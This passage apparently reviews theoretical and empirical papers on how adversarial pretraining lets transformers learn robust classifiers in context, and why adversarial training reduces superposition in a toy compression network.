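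Each task has two Gaussian classes with opposite means. All tasks use the same mean vector μ and covariance Σ, but with a different random rotation for each task. The transformer receives N clean labelled examples and then a query, which an ℓ2 attacker has perturbed by less than the length of μ. The transformer's attention layers are linear, a common simplification in theoretical work.

For any one task, before rotation, the classifier with the lowest possible robust error is linear, with weights

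(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ,

where τ is zero without an attack and grows with the budget. This is again a ridge-like correction that reduces the influence of directions with small variance. In the earlier example with two Gaussian features, the best weights without an attack are 2 and 15. At an attack budget of 1, τ is about 0.7 and the weights become 1.18 and 0.81. Robust accuracy rises from 27.7% to 88.3%, and standard accuracy falls from 99.98% to 99.2%.

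The transformer has to compute these weights from the examples. In the paper's construction, one layer produces the averaging classifier, whose weights approach μ as N grows. Each additional layer multiplies by the second-moment matrix of the examples, so L layers can combine μ, Σμ and so on up to Σ^(L−1)μ. Let r be the number of distinct variances among the directions in which μ has a component. With at least r layers, the transformer can approach the best robust classifier on every task.

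Theorem 3.4 shows that adversarial pretraining finds such a transformer if the optimiser reaches the global minimum of the training loss. With T pretraining tasks, the robust error is within O(1/√T + 1/N) of the best possible. A separate theorem proves convergence for gradient descent with infinitely small steps, but only for two layers, r ≤ 2, and a single trainable matrix.

Standard pretraining leaves a fixed gap in robust error if r is at least 2, even with unlimited tasks and examples. If r = 1 there is no gap, because adding τ to equal variances rescales the weights without changing their direction. The loss of standard accuracy mentioned earlier can also appear only when r is at least 2, because the formula for the weights gives the same standard and robust classifier when r = 1. In the block feature model, a single block behaves like r = 1, and two informative blocks with different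 variances behave like r = 2.

The paper also proves that, for a fixed excess error, one example in the prompt can be enough for standard prediction, while robust prediction needs a number proportional to √d.

The theorems extend an earlier single-layer result by Kumano and colleagues (2026). Their data had features of only two sizes in a fixed orientation, and they bounded the average margin under attack. The average margin does not determine how many predictions the attacker can flip, so those bounds did not directly guarantee robust accuracy.

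In simulations with 100 features and r = 10, a ten-layer transformer with adversarial pretraining essentially reached the best robust error, while one with standard pretraining stayed far from it. Two layers were nearly enough, so the condition on depth is sufficient but not necessary. The paper also tested six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention on pairs of image classes that were absent from pretraining. On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered standard accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8% and standard accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%.

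The "unseen" tasks in the theory have the same μ and Σ as the training tasks up to rotation, so pretraining can learn the right amount of shrinkage once for all of them. A new task with different variances would need a different τ, and the theorems do not cover that case. They also assume that the attacker perturbs only the query, not the examples.

### Robust training and superposition

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025) reported that adversarial training reduces superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* proposes that this happens because adversarial training discards non-robust features, leaving fewer to store.

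The evidence comes from a toy network trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. In the main experiment, 30 features are robust, with values up to 6, and 70 are non-robust, with values up to 0.2. Most features are zero in any one input. The ℓ2 budget is a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 1, which is several times the largest value of a non-robust feature. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels.

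That measurement fits the linear rule that adversarial training discards features the attacker can overwhelm. But the task has no labels, so the features are non-robust only because they are small. The study also measures superposition by the total squared size of the weights, which falls both when the network drops features and when it only shrinks their weights.

The proposed explanation is that non-robust features add to the reconstruction error under attack and that their directions overlap harmfully with those of other features. The paper calls this argument conceptual and does not derive it. The evidence for the overlap is also hard to interpret, because the printed formula compares the network's 20 dimensions with one another instead of its 100 features.

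Another experiment in the same paper counts against this explanation. All 100 features had the same distribution, so none was less robust than the others. Adversarial training still made the network drop more features than standard training did, and it still reduced superposition. The study covered only sparsity levels at which this difference appeared, but the difference cannot be due to two types of feature, because the data contained only one. A simpler possibility is that the attack penalises large weights on every feature, as it does in a linear classifier, and that the network drops features whose benefit no longer outweighs this penalty.
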